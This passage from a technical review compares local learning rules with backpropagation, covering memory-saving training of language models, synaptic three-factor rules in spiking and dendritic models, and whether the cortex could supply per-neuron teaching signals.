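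Several processors can also train a model without pipelining if each holds a full copy and trains on different text, so that none has to wait for another's layers. At the original small-batch size, this was the fastest arrangement for the 96-layer model, though it needed 40 GB per processor, compared with 5 GB for SOLO's pipeline. In the 2B pretraining runs, both methods divided the text among four processors, and SOLO was slower but used less memory. It processed 53,000 tokens per second using 43 GB per processor with two blocks, and 46,000 using 27 GB with four. Backpropagation processed 62,000 using 48 GB.

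Backpropagation can also save memory by recomputing activities. In the eight-processor pipeline, this lowered activity memory to 2.1 GB, slightly less than SOLO needed, but slowed training to three quarters of its usual speed. SOLO's advantage is clearest when the connections between processors are slow. When Yin and colleagues limited the link between two processors to 1 gigabit per second, pipelined backpropagation lost half its speed and SOLO lost about 1%. They simulated the slow link inside one machine and haven't yet trained across several machines.

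### Fine-tuning a model that already works

A pretrained model already has useful features, so its lower layers may not need the error from a new task. Shi, Han and colleagues tested this in *Rethinking Local Learning* (2026), using a method called LoPT on models with 4 to 8 billion weights. LoPT places one stop-gradient in the middle of the network. The upper half trains on the new task as usual. The lower half trains with a small head that reconstructs the token embeddings, the lists of numbers that enter the first layer. This encourages the lower half to preserve information without specializing in the task.

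LoPT reduced peak memory by 23% to 36% in supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns from example answers. In reinforcement learning, where the model learns from rewards for its own answers, LoPT reduced peak memory during weight updates by 21% to 24%. After reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, LoPT models' scores on the matching test, GSM8K, were within 0.4 points of those from end-to-end training.

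Supervised fine-tuning produced much larger differences, mostly because end-to-end training damaged the model. When Shi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, its GSM8K score fell from 69.7% to 46.6% with end-to-end training but rose to 72.1% with LoPT. The average across seven tests was 64.9% before fine-tuning, 57.9% after end-to-end training and 65.1% after LoPT. LoPT therefore prevented forgetting, but these tests show little sign that the model learned much.

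Much of this protection could come from keeping the task's gradient out of the lower half. In two tests on another model, freezing the lower half gave average scores 1.2 and 1.6 points below LoPT, so reconstruction also helps. Cutting that model into four blocks instead of two lowered the scores on most tests.

Predicting the next token works as a local loss for pretraining, but when Shi and colleagues used it to train the lower half of a pretrained model, the average score fell from 70.7% to 51.5%. The lower half was never trained to make that prediction itself, and learning to do so disrupts the features that the upper half relies on.

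*ZeroLock* (Dai, Li et al., 2026) nevertheless uses next-token prediction at every cut when fine-tuning, but limits how much each block can change. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains only small added matrices, a common technique called LoRA. All the heads predict through the same frozen output layer, an idea close to SOLO's. The local loss also penalizes a block for departing from the previous block's prediction, so each block has to improve that prediction only a little. ZeroLock used 26.5% less memory than methods based on backpropagation and processed 4.9% more tokens per second. Dai and colleagues also prove a bound on the final loss, but it grows with each block's distance from its own local optimum, so it guarantees little when the blocks can't solve their local tasks well.

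### Blocks that remove noise

All these methods keep forward locking, because a block needs the output of the block below. *DiffusionBlocks* (Shing, Koyama and Akiba, 2025) removes it by giving each block a different task. Suppose the text so far is "The capital of France is" and the next token is "Paris". The method adds random noise to the embedding of "Paris" and trains a block to recover the token from the noisy embedding and the preceding words. The first block trains with very strong noise, so it must rely almost entirely on the preceding words. The last block trains with weak noise, which leaves the embedding nearly enough to identify the token. To generate text, the model starts from pure noise and runs the blocks in order.

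During training, each block's input comes from text with added noise, not from another block, so the blocks can train at different times or on different machines without exchanging anything. The memory saving is less than proportional to the number of blocks, because the model processes both a clean and a noisy version of each text, which doubles the sequence length.

Shing and colleagues tested a 12-layer model trained in four blocks. They scored its output with MAUVE, which measures how closely generated text resembles human text on a scale from 0 to 1. On single sentences, the block-trained model scored 0.71, compared with 0.50 for a model trained end to end. On longer web texts, it scored 0.82, compared with 0.85. The end-to-end model sampled at random from the likely tokens, while the block-trained model always took the most likely one, and this difference alone can change the scores.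 Shing and colleagues could not easily compute an ordinary perplexity for the block-trained model, so its results can't be compared with those of SOLO or of Moon and colleagues.

A second experiment used a masked diffusion model, which learns to fill in hidden characters. The model needed 1.45 bits per character on text from Wikipedia when trained in three blocks, compared with 1.56 when trained end to end. This comparison is cleaner because the original model already learned to restore text at many levels of masking, so dividing those levels among the blocks changed its task very little.

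Sushma, Nagarsekar and colleagues (2026) reduce forward locking in *Breaking Chains with Trees*. In a network of eight blocks, their method uses the input and the correct answer to estimate the activity halfway up the network, then fills in the quarter points, and then the rest, which takes three rounds instead of eight sequential steps. They report competitive results on WikiText-103, but that dataset is small for a language model. Yin and colleagues note that the largest model, with 774 million weights, trained on it repeatedly.

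## Turning a local loss into a rule for a synapse

A computer can apply a local loss to a whole layer with a few matrix multiplications. In a brain, each synapse has to change its own strength using the signals present there. A local loss can therefore describe learning in a brain only if it breaks down into updates that single synapses could carry out.

### The three factors

Take a layer that learns from its own classifier, and consider the synapse from neuron $j$ to neuron $i$. Its weight changes by

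$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta \; x_j \; f'(a_i) \; m_i, \qquad m_i = -\sum_c K_{ic}\, e_c.$$

Here $x_j$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $a_i$ is the total input to the receiving neuron, and $f'$ is the slope of its response. The teaching signal $m_i$ is the sum of the classifier's errors $e_c$ over all classes, each multiplied by a return weight $K_{ic}$. In the earlier example of a two-neuron layer, the synapse from the second input to the first neuron had an input of 2, a slope of 1 and a teaching signal of −1.462. With a learning rate of 0.1, the synapse's weight fell by 0.292.

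Neuroscientists call an update of this form a three-factor rule, because it multiplies a presynaptic term (the incoming activity), a postsynaptic term (the slope) and a third signal (the teaching signal). The incoming activity already reaches the synapse and the slope depends only on the state of the receiving cell, so only the teaching signal has to come from somewhere else.

Backpropagation has the same first two factors, but its third factor sums the errors of the next layer's neurons instead of the classifier's errors. The sum of the classifier's errors can use fixed return weights, but it still differs from neuron to neuron, so every neuron needs its own return connection from each class. Forward-Forward needs only one number per example for the whole layer.

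### When the teaching signal arrives late

The equation multiplies three quantities as if they were present at the same moment. But a spike, the brief electrical pulse a neuron sends, ends within a few milliseconds, and the error arrives only after the signal has travelled to the classifier and back. In a network that sends errors down from the output, the delay grows with the number of layers above. Kaiser, Mostafa and Neftci (2018), in *Synaptic Plasticity Dynamics for Deep Continuous Local Learning (DECOLLE)*, call this the loop duration problem.

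A synapse could bridge the gap with a trace, a chemical or electrical quantity that jumps when a spike arrives and then fades. In time steps of length $\Delta t$, a simple trace follows

$$P_j(t + \Delta t) = \alpha\, P_j(t) + (1 - \alpha)\, S_j(t), \qquad \alpha = e^{-\Delta t/\tau},$$

where $S_j$ is 1 if neuron $j$ has just fired and 0 otherwise, and $\tau$ sets how fast the trace fades. The learning rule then uses $P_j$ in place of $x_j$. With $\tau$ at 20 milliseconds, 37% of a spike's contribution remains after 20 milliseconds, but less than 0.01% remains after 200.

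A slower trace lasts longer but mixes inputs together. Suppose $\tau$ is one second, a new image appears every 200 milliseconds, and the teaching signal for each image arrives 200 milliseconds after the image has gone. If all the images drive the synapse equally, only 15% of the trace comes from the matching image when the signal arrives. Another 18% comes from the current image, and the rest comes from earlier ones. If the images come in random order, the contributions from the other images should average out over many examples, but learning will be slow and noisy.

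A local classifier keeps the feedback loop short however deep the network is, because signals only have to travel from the layer to its classifier and back. This doesn't help if the label itself arrives late, for example when an animal learns what it saw only seconds later.

### Spiking neurons with random readouts

Kaiser and colleagues built a network of spiking neurons around this short loop. Mostafa, a co-author, had earlier trained ordinary networks with fixed random heads, and DECOLLE attaches the same kind of head to each spiking layer. The rule is

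$$\Delta w_{ij} = -\eta \; P_j \; \sigma'(U_i) \; \sum_k G_{ki}\,(Y_k - \hat{Y}_k),$$

where $G$ holds the fixed random weights of the readout, $Y_k$ is the readout's output, and $\hat{Y}_k$ is its target.

The trace $P_j$ describes how recent spikes from neuron $j$ have affected the receiving cell's voltage. The network already computes this trace to determine when the cell fires, so learning needs no extra memory. All synapses from the same neuron can share one trace if their effects fade at the same rate.

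The middle factor needs a substitute because a neuron either fires or doesn't, so the true slope of its response is zero everywhere except at the firing threshold, where it is infinite. Kaiser and colleagues replace this slope with a function of the neuron's voltage $U_i$ that is 1 within half a unit of the threshold and 0 elsewhere. A synapse therefore changes only when the neuron's voltage is near the threshold. They compare this with biological models in which plasticity requires the membrane voltage to be within a certain window.

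The third factor is the readout's error, which returns through weights that match $G$ in sign but vary randomly in size. The equation treats the readout as instantaneous. Real readout neurons would add a delay, so Kaiser and colleagues suggest that these neurons would have to react faster than the ones they train.

The main test used recordings of 11 hand and arm gestures from a camera that reports changes in brightness at each pixel. A network with three convolutional layers, trained with the local rule, misclassified 4.5% of the test recordings. SLAYER, a spiking network trained by backpropagation through time, misclassified 6.4%, and a larger non-spiking video network misclassified 5.5%. The three networks differ in architecture as well as in training, so the comparison doesn't show that the local rule learns better. Backpropagation through time stores the network's activity at every time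 step, which means 500 copies for a half-second clip in one-millisecond steps. It needed too much memory for Kaiser and colleagues to train their own network with it on a second task, moving handwritten digits. With the local rule, that network had an error of 0.96%.

### Comparing two images

Training on a classifier's error requires the exact label and a separate feedback signal for every class. In *Kernelized information bottleneck leads to biologically plausible 3-factor Hebbian learning*, Pogodin and Latham (2020) derived a rule that needs only a signal indicating whether the current image belongs to the same class as the previous one.

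Their local loss uses HSIC, the measure of statistical dependence that Sakamoto and Sato used to compare layers. Each layer minimizes

$$\text{pHSIC}(Z, Z) - \gamma\, \text{pHSIC}(Y, Z),$$

where $Z$ is the layer's activity and $Y$ is the label. The first term makes the layer discard information, and the second makes it keep what depends on the label. The usual estimate of HSIC involves three examples at a time, so a network would have to remember many past inputs. In pHSIC, short for plausible HSIC, an approximation removes the three-way term, and two successive inputs are enough.

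For two images $A$ and $B$ and a layer without a nonlinearity, gradient descent gives

$$\Delta W \propto M\,(z_A - z_B)(x_A - x_B)^{\top}, \qquad M = -\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\Big(\gamma\, \tilde{k}(y_A, y_B) - 2\,\tilde{k}(z_A, z_B)\Big)\, k(z_A, z_B).$$

The presynaptic and postsynaptic factors are now changes in activity from one image to the next. The third factor, $M$, depends on two similarities. The similarity of the labels, $k(y_A, y_B)$, is 1 or −1/9 with ten classes, as in the similarity-matching loss. The similarity of the layer's two activity patterns, $k(z_A, z_B)$, is 1 when the patterns are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart, at a rate set by $\sigma$. The tilde means that the average similarity has been subtracted.

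Suppose the two patterns have a similarity of 0.5, the average is 0.3, $\sigma$ is 1 and $\gamma$ is 2. If the images belong to the same class, $M$ is −0.8, and the update makes the layer's responses to them more alike. If they belong to different classes, $M$ is 0.31, and the update makes the responses less alike.

The label part of $M$ is the same for every neuron in the network. Pogodin and Latham suggest that it could come from another sense, such as smell indicating that two objects seen one after the other are different. The activity part is specific to each layer. It could come from cells that average activity across the layer, such as dopamine neurons or glia, the non-neuronal cells that surround synapses.

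This simple version works poorly in wide layers, where the similarity function has to compare very long lists of numbers. Pogodin and Latham therefore sort the neurons into groups and compare only how much the activity varies within each group. The resulting update is a three-factor rule only if the neurons also pass on normalized activity,

$$r_n = \frac{z_n - \bar{z}}{u^{\,p}},$$

where $\bar{z}$ is the average activity of the neuron's group, $u$ is the variance within the group plus a small constant, and $p$ is a fixed exponent. Dividing a neuron's activity by a measure of its neighbours' activity is called divisive normalization, and physiologists have found it in the visual cortex and elsewhere. The weight from neuron $m$ to neuron $n$ then changes by

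$$\Delta w_{nm} \propto M_g \left( r_n^A r_m^A - r_n^B r_m^B \right),$$

where $M_g$ is a version of $M$ for the receiving neuron's group.

The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for a seven-layer convolutional network with divisive normalization.

| Training | Standard width | Double width |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation | 91.0 | 90.9 |
| Local classifiers, exact return weights | 90.5 | 91.3 |
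| Local classifiers, random return weights | 81.0 | 81.2 |
| Three-factor rule | 86.2 | 90.4 |

At double width, the rule comes within half a point of backpropagation. A classifier with random return weights does nine points worse, even though it uses far more information. The gap between the rule and backpropagation is larger in other set-ups. With a better optimizer and batch normalization, the double-width network reached 91.0% with the rule and 94.3% with backpropagation. A small fully connected network reached 46.4% with the rule and 60.3% with backpropagation.

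Pogodin and Latham also relaxed the biological constraints in two ways in their experiments. They trained on batches of images instead of successive pairs, to save computing time, and they let the convolutional layers share weights between locations.

### Predicting what comes after a glance

Greedy InfoMax needs no labels, not even same-or-different ones, but to use it a brain would have to recall random comparison patches exactly and compare them all at once. *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* (Illing, Ventura and colleagues, 2020) uses eye movements to present the comparisons one at a time.

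While the eyes rest on an object, what a neuron responds to now should predict what it responds to a moment later. After a saccade, a rapid jump of the eyes to something else, the prediction should fail. A layer's activity $c$ at one moment predicts its activity $z$ a short time $\delta$ later through trainable weights $W^{\text{pred}}$, and the match between prediction and activity gives a score:

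$$u_t = z_t^{\top}\, W^{\text{pred}}\, c_{t-\delta}, \qquad L_t = \max(0,\; 1 - y_t u_t).$$

The sign $y_t$ is +1 if the eyes have stayed still and −1 if they have moved. The loss is zero once the score is above 1 during a fixation or below −1 after a saccade. The rule for a synapse, which Illing and colleagues call CLAPP, is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \gamma_t \; \big(W^{\text{pred}} c_{t-\delta}\big)_i \; f'(a_i)\, x_j.$$

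The last two terms are the usual postsynaptic and presynaptic factors. The other two together form the teaching signal:

- The factor $\gamma_t$ is the same for the whole layer. It is positive during a fixation, negative after a saccade, and zero if the layer's score is already good enough. Illing and colleagues relate it to the strong activity that saccades cause throughout the visual pathway.
- The prediction differs from neuron to neuron. It arrives at the apical dendrites, the branches at the top of a cortical cell, and affects how synapses change without affecting the cell's firing.

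The prediction has to persist until the next input arrives. Illing and colleagues argue that it can, because dendritic activity can last 50 to 100 milliseconds, compared with 2 to 10 milliseconds in the cell body. A second update, added to this one, trains the neurons that made the prediction. It runs in the opposite direction in time and needs a trace of the earlier presynaptic activity.

The experiments simulate this by showing a six-layer network the patches of one photograph in order and then switching to another. The table gives the percentage accuracy on STL-10 of a linear classifier trained on the learned features.

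| Training without labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| End-to-end, original contrastive loss | 81.1 |
| End-to-end, fixation-or-saccade loss | 80.3 |
| Two blocks of three layers | 77.6 |
| Single layers, 16 saccades compared at once | 75.0 |
| Single layers, one comparison at a time (CLAPP) | 73.6 |

Stopping gradients between layers causes most of the drop in accuracy, and the changes that make the rule fit a synapse cause much less of it. CLAPP also beat layers trained with local classifiers, which reached 66.3% but could use only the few labelled images. In tests on speech and video, Illing and colleagues kept the simultaneous comparisons because the full rule would have taken too long to converge.

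### A teaching signal from within the cell

CLAPP reverses the direction of learning after every saccade. Nobody has established that the brain can do this so quickly, as Halvagal and Zenke (2023), in *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations*, point out. Their rule, latent predictive learning, needs neither the reversal nor a signal from outside the cell:

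$$\frac{dw_j}{dt} = \eta\, x_j\, f'(a) \left( -\frac{dz}{dt} + \frac{\lambda}{\sigma_z^2}\,(z - \bar{z}) \right).$$

Here $z$ is the receiving neuron's activity, and $\bar{z}$ and $\sigma_z^2$ are its recent average and variance. The first term in the brackets opposes changes in $z$, so the neuron learns to respond similarly to consecutive inputs. These inputs often show the same object, because objects usually stay in view while their angle and lighting change.

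This term alone would silence the neuron, because a constant response of zero never changes. The second term prevents that by strengthening active synapses when the neuron responds more than usual and weakening them when it responds less. This is a form of Hebbian learning, in which synapses change according to the activity of the two neurons they join. Dividing the second term by the variance keeps it from growing out of control.

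Suppose a neuron's average activity is 3, its variance is 4 and $\lambda$ is 1. If its activity is steady at 6, the bracket equals 0.75 and its active synapses grow stronger. If its activity is instead rising through 6 at a rate of 2, the bracket equals −1.25 and those synapses grow weaker.

The cell could keep $\bar{z}$ and $\sigma_z^2$ as slowly changing internal quantities. Experiments support something like $\bar{z}$, a threshold between strengthening and weakening that shifts with a neuron's past activity. The dependence on variance is a prediction of the model. Deep networks also need a third mechanism to stop all the neurons in a layer from learning the same feature. In Halvagal and Zenke's model, inhibitory neurons whose synapses also learn do this. Without this mechanism, the features were less useful than raw pixels.

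With all these parts, a linear classifier on the final layer reached 63.2% on STL-10 and 59.4% on CIFAR-10. Backpropagating the same objective through the whole network gave 72.5% and 70.4%. Without the predictive term, accuracy on STL-10 fell to 27.0%.

Halvagal and Zenke also tested a spiking version with 100 excitatory and 25 inhibitory neurons. It learned to follow slowly changing inputs but largely not shuffled copies of them. The rule also reproduced spike-timing-dependent plasticity, in which a synapse tends to strengthen when the sending neuron fires just before the receiving one and weaken when the order is reversed. The network was a single recurrent layer, so the test doesn't show that the rule can train a deep spiking network.

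### Learning with no error at all

SoftHebb goes further and drops the prediction as well. *SoftHebb* (2021) introduced the rule for shallow networks, and Journé, Garcia Rodriguez and colleagues (2022), in *Hebbian Deep Learning Without Feedback*, extended it to several layers. The neurons in a layer compete, and each synapse changes according to

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\, y_i\,(x_j - a_i w_{ij}), \qquad y_i = \frac{e^{a_i/\tau}}{\sum_l e^{a_l/\tau}}.$$

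Here $\tau$ sets how sharp the competition is. The output $y_i$ is close to 1 for a clear winner and close to 0 for the others. In the cortex, inhibition between neighbouring neurons could produce this competition. The rule has no third factor.

A winning neuron moves its weights towards the input. If its weights are 0.6 and 0.8 and the input is (1, 0), its total input is 0.6, and the bracket equals 0.64 for the first weight and −0.48 for the second. With $\eta y_i$ at 0.1, the weights become 0.664 and 0.752. The subtracted term keeps the length of the weight vector close to 1. Journé and colleagues also reverse the sign of the update for every neuron except the most active one, which moves the other neurons' weights away from the input.

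They trained each layer in turn on a single pass over the images, then added a linear classifier trained with labels. The network reached 80.3% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.0% for a network of the same depth trained by backpropagation. On ImageNet it reached 27.3%. Belilovsky and colleagues got more than twice that with a linear classifier on every layer, though they used a different network.

A more elaborate system reaches about the same accuracy on CIFAR-10. In *Unsupervised Local Plasticity in a Multi-Frequency VisNet Hierarchy*, Fatan Serj, Parraga and Otazu (2026) combine Hebbian updates with three other local rules, including one that weakens links between neurons that fire together. The system scored 80.1% on CIFAR-10 and 47.6% on CIFAR-100, which is 5.7 and 7.5 points below a similarly sized network trained with backpropagation. Much of the accuracy comes from hand-designed filters,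 since the system scored 61.4% on CIFAR-10 before any learning. Fatan Serj and colleagues used labels to choose the settings, but not to train the features.

### Why deep layers need the target

Baldi and Sadowski (2015), in *A Theory of Local Learning, the Learning Channel*, give a general reason to expect a limit on rules like SoftHebb's. They define a learning rule as local if it uses only variables available at the synapse, and they insist that each model state which variables those are. For a hidden layer without a teaching signal, the variables are the activity of the two neurons and the current weight:

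$$\Delta w_{ij} = F(z_i,\, x_j,\, w_{ij}).$$

Suppose every hidden layer learns this way and only the output layer receives the target. The gradient of the final error with respect to a hidden weight is an average over all $M$ training examples,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_{ij}} = \frac{1}{M} \sum_{t=1}^{M} \delta_i(t)\, x_j(t).$$

This average must be zero at the best possible weights. The error $\delta_i$ depends on the targets, so in general the best hidden weights do too. But the rule never uses the targets, so the hidden weights it reaches depend only on the inputs and can't be the best ones except by coincidence.

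For example, if CIFAR-10 images were labelled by background brightness instead of by object, SoftHebb would still learn exactly the same hidden layers, although the two tasks call for different features.

The problem may not show up in small experiments. Baldi and Sadowski trained networks with one hidden layer on every yes-or-no function of two or three binary inputs, using unsupervised rules for the hidden layer. The networks learned all 16 functions of two inputs and all 256 of three, compared with 14 and 104 for a single layer. Baldi and Sadowski warn that this success raises false hopes for larger problems.

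They also went too far in concluding that purely local learning was bound to fail on tasks such as recognizing handwritten digits, since the network of Journé and colleagues later reached 99.4% accuracy on that task. The proof shows that such rules generally miss the best weights, but not by how much. Photographs of different objects differ in ways that a network can discover without labels, so features learned from the images alone can still be useful.

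To learn an arbitrary relation between inputs and outputs, the hidden layers need what Baldi and Sadowski call a learning channel, a path that brings them information about the target. A local classifier provides one by making the target, in their terms, a local variable at every layer. Mostafa and colleagues stress that this works even though no error comes from the layer above.

Even simpler channels can work to some extent. In *Learning Without Feedback*, Frenkel, Lefebvre and Bol (2021) send the label itself to each hidden layer through fixed random weights, with no classifier. When the network's outputs lie between 0 and 1, the label gives the sign of each output error, because the output for the correct class can only be too low and the others only too high. Journé and colleagues list the method's accuracy on CIFAR-10 as 65.6%.

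Giving each layer the label meets only part of the requirement. The error $\delta_i$ also depends on the weights of all the layers above, and a local classifier provides no information about those weights. This is why greedy training can still fail on tasks such as the four-sign parity, even though every layer has the label.

### Errors inside a dendrite

Two recent rules put the comparison between target and activity inside the cell. Lv, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Dendritic Localized Learning*, divide each neuron into three compartments. The basal dendrites, at the bottom of the cell, receive the input $u_i$ from the layer below. The apical dendrites receive an expected value $v_i$ from above, and the cell body computes the difference. The rule is

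$$\Delta w_{ij} = \eta\; u_j \; f'(a_i)\; (v_i - u_i).$$

The cell contains all three factors, but the expected values start from the label at the output layer. Once these values settle, each layer's error equals the next layer's error sent back through a separate set of weights that also learn. This is backpropagation's recursion without weight transport, so the rule keeps the coordination between layers that local classifiers give up, but each layer still depends on the layers above it.

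In a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, the rule reached 70.9% accuracy, compared with 75.1% for backpropagation, 72.2% for local losses and 59.6% for feedback alignment. Lv and colleagues nevertheless rate local losses as less plausible, because that method uses symmetric weights within each layer and separate phases for computing and learning. Their own rule did much worse on text, where a recurrent network trained with it predicted the next character of a novel correctly 33.7% of the time, compared with 51.9% for backpropagation.

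Real dendrites branch, and each branch has its own voltage. Safaai, Richards and Sabatini (2026), in *Shunting Inhibition and Dendritic Branching Shape Local Credit Assignment*, derived the exact gradient for a synapse on such a branch:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial g_j} = x_j\, R_n\, (E_j - V_n)\; \cdot\; \frac{\partial L}{\partial V_n}.$$

Here $g_j$ is the strength of the synapse, $V_n$ is the voltage of its branch, $R_n$ is the branch's resistance, and $E_j$ is the voltage towards which the synapse pulls the branch. Everything before the dot is available at the synapse. For an excitatory synapse with $E_j = 1$, the term $E_j - V_n$ is 0.8 on a branch at 0.2 and 0.2 on a branch at 0.8. If the other terms are equal, the same teaching signal changes the synapse on the first branch four times as much.

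The last term is the teaching signal, which in principle differs from branch to branch. It equals the error at the cell body multiplied by the electrical gain along the path to the branch. Safaai and colleagues replaced it with simpler signals, mostly a single number broadcast to many branches. On three tasks based on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing, accuracy was then five to six points lower than with backpropagation in the same network. Giving each neuron its own error, shared among its branches, closed most of that gap. The rule therefore worked with approximate information about a synapse's place in the tree, but it required a teaching signal specific to each neuron.

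## Whether the brain could deliver a teaching signal to every area

The rule that Safaai and colleagues derived needs a teaching signal for each neuron. A circuit inside each cortical area could compute this signal, as a local head does, or higher areas could send it down, as in backpropagation. A chemical such as dopamine could also broadcast a signal across the cortex, but every neuron would then receive the same one.

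### A readout in every area

Recordings from monkeys show that single neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, each respond to a broad range of object categories. Mostafa and colleagues argue that their fixed random heads produce the same broad tuning, because each head connects every neuron to every category.

Local errors also arrive sooner. If each step takes 10 milliseconds, a local error arrives after 20 milliseconds, when 37% of the 20-millisecond synaptic trace described earlier remains. If the signal has to travel up through five areas and back down, the error arrives after 100 milliseconds, when less than 1% of the trace remains.

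Broad tuning is weak evidence for local heads, though, because networks trained by backpropagation also spread information about a category over many neurons. The recordings also come from near the top of the visual hierarchy, but a local classifier would have to produce category errors in primary visual cortex (V1) too, where neurons respond mainly to edges at particular positions and angles.

Every area would also need an extra circuit for the readout. A dense readout for 1,000 categories would need 1,000 connections from each neuron and 1,000 back to it, a large share of the several thousand synapses on a typical cortical neuron. The same neuron would also need positive weights for some categories and negative weights for others.

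Real neurons can't easily do this because of Dale's principle, which *The brain as a blueprint* (Etter, 2025) describes as a key difference between brains and artificial networks. A neuron releases either excitatory or inhibitory transmitters, so an excitatory neuron can lower a class's score only through an inhibitory one. The return path has the same problem, and each detour adds a synapse to the loop. However, Etter cites artificial networks that obey the principle and train as efficiently as ordinary ones, provided that inhibition centres and rescales the excitatory signals.

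### Where the label would come from

Labels are a more basic problem. A child sees dogs far more often than anyone names one. Even when someone says "dog," the brain would have to turn the sound into a category signal and deliver it to every visual area while those areas were still responding to the dog.

Dopamine reaches many areas, but it seems to signal how much better or worse an outcome was than expected, which is a single number and can't identify one category out of 1,000. Etter considers such global signals unlikely to be the main source of instructions for individual synapses. They could still help determine when synapses change, and in which direction.

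The cortex has a circuit that could control when learning occurs. Inhibitory cells that contain the peptide somatostatin normally suppress activity in the apical dendrites, where many inputs from higher areas arrive. Another class of inhibitory cell, which responds strongly to signals about reward and attention, reduces this suppression by inhibiting the somatostatin cells. Broadcasting such a signal could therefore switch on learning in many areas at once. Each neuron would still need its own signal to determine whether it should become more or less active.

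Weaker signals can sometimes replace the label. The rule of Pogodin and Latham needs to know only whether two inputs belong to the same class, and that of Illing and colleagues only whether the eyes have moved. In *Stimulus-to-stimulus learning in RNNs with cortical inductive biases*, a model neuron takes its target from a second stimulus. Suppose the smell of food drives the cell body while the sound of a bell reaches the dendrite. The synapses on the dendrite change by

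$$\Delta W = \eta(S)\,\big[f(V_{\text{soma}}) - f(p\,V_{\text{dendrite}})\big]\,P.$$

The function $f$ converts a voltage into a firing rate, $p$ accounts for the signal lost between the dendrite and the cell body, and $P$ is the effect of the incoming spikes. The learning rate $\eta$ depends on a surprise signal $S$. If the smell makes the cell fire ten times a second and the dendrite's input predicts four, the difference is six, so the active synapses grow stronger. They stop changing once the bell alone predicts the right rate.

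This neuron needs no classifier because the comparison takes place inside the cell, but a signal about the smell still has to reach it. If a hierarchy learned this way, every area would need a second input worth predicting.

### Cortical areas as blocks

Local training has worked best in the forms that least resemble a brain. On ImageNet, it matched end-to-end training when it used long blocks or deep heads, which still use backpropagation internally. If a block corresponds to a cortical area, that area would have to run backpropagation across its own stages, which would again require backward weights that match the forward ones. Shrinking each block to a single layer of neurons with a linear head leaves only one backward step but lowers accuracy.

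The brain's architecture may compensate for some of this loss. *Increasing Width Allows Greedy Layer-wise Training to Rival End-to-End Backpropagation* points out that the brain's networks are much shallower and wider than modern artificial ones. In theory, the complexity of the functions a network can represent grows exponentially with depth but not with width, so deep networks would tend to be best if learning were unrestricted. But when each layer learns alone, every extra layer can lose information, so it is safer to make the network wider than deeper.

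The width experiments fit this argument. Making an eight-layer network 16 times wider raised accuracy by 12.0 points with greedy training but by less than 0.1 points with end-to-end training. Mansur and Zylberberg suggest that the brain may be wide and shallow because this shape works best with local learning rules.

The case is a little weaker than these numbers suggest, because of the late decline in end-to-end accuracy described earlier. These networks are also limited evidence about evolution. Neurons are slow, so an animal that has to react quickly benefits from having few stages, however it learns. A shallow brain would also make backpropagation easier, because errors would cross fewer areas. Cortical areas are connected in loops, so a signal can pass through the same area several times, which makes the brain deeper in practice than a count of its areas suggests.

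### Feedback that carries something close to a gradient

If the brain learned by strict local training, the dense connections from higher cortical areas to lower ones would play no role in learning. They could serve attention or expectation instead, so their existence doesn't prove that they carry error signals. But a rival view is that carrying error signals is one of their functions.

Timothy Lillicrap, Geoffrey Hinton and three colleagues made the best-known version of this case in a 2020 review, *Backpropagation and the brain*. They proposed that feedback slightly changes a neuron's activity, and that the size of this change can replace the error. If a neuron fires ten times a second without feedback and twelve times with it, the difference of two would strengthen its active synapses. The brain would then need neither an exact gradient nor a separate network to carry errors.

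Later models, such as the dendritic rule of Lv and colleagues, keep input from below and feedback from above in different parts of the cell. This separation fits the anatomy of cortical neurons and would remove the need for separate forward and backward phases.

The feedback connections would still need suitable strengths. *Credit Assignment via Neural Manifold Noise Correlation* (Kang, Richards and Sabatini, 2026) shows how a network could learn them by trial and error. The network adds a little noise to a layer's activity and observes how the output changes. If extra activity in a neuron tends to raise the score for "cat", the feedback connection from "cat" to that neuron grows stronger. After many trials, the connection strengths reflect each neuron's actual effect on the output, including how the layers in between change its signal.

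With independent noise in every neuron, this takes a very large number of trials. But the activity of real neurons varies together, in far fewer dimensions than there are neurons, and Kang and colleagues find that most of the useful gradient lies in those dimensions too. For a layer of $n$ neurons whose activity varies in $d$ dimensions, the expected squared cosine between the estimated gradient and the true one after $k$ trials is about

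$$\frac{k}{k+n+1} \;\text{ with independent noise}, \qquad \frac{\alpha k}{k+d+1} \;\text{ with shared noise},$$

where $\alpha$ is the fraction of the squared gradient that lies in the $d$ dimensions. Take 10,000 neurons, 100 dimensions, 100 trials and $\alpha = 0.5$. Independent noise then gives an estimate about 84 degrees from the true gradient, which is hardly better than a random direction. Shared noise gives one about 60 degrees away. With unlimited trials, independent noise would eventually win, because shared noise never finds the other half of the gradient.

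In a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, shared noise performed almost as well as backpropagation. On ImageNet, it did better than independent noise but worse than backpropagation. Sending errors straight from the output to every layer worked poorly at that scale, so Kang and colleagues passed them down one layer at a time. Their method addresses weight transport, but they acknowledge that it doesn't by itself solve the other biological problems, such as the need for separate forward and backward passes.

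Supporters of this view can also point to performance, since Al Mubasher and Awad find that the largest networks yet trained still rely on backpropagation or methods closely derived from it. They also caution against reading too much into this, because today's processors suit large batches of dense arithmetic much better than the sparse, irregular updates of a brain, so a learning rule that does badly on a graphics processor might do well in a brain.

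### Opposite signals for neurons with opposite roles

Testing any of this in an animal is hard because nobody knows what a given neuron should do to improve behavior. In *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) solved this problem by deciding for themselves what certain neurons should do. They imaged large neurons in layer 5 of the retrosplenial cortex in six mice and selected eight or ten neurons in each mouse. They randomly assigned half to a group called P+ and half to a group called P−.

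A grating on a screen rotated towards a target angle when the P+ neurons were more active and away from it when the P− neurons were more active. Mice earned a drop of sugar water if they brought the grating to the target angle within 28 seconds. Over 14 days they succeeded more often and more quickly, mostly because the P− neurons became less active.

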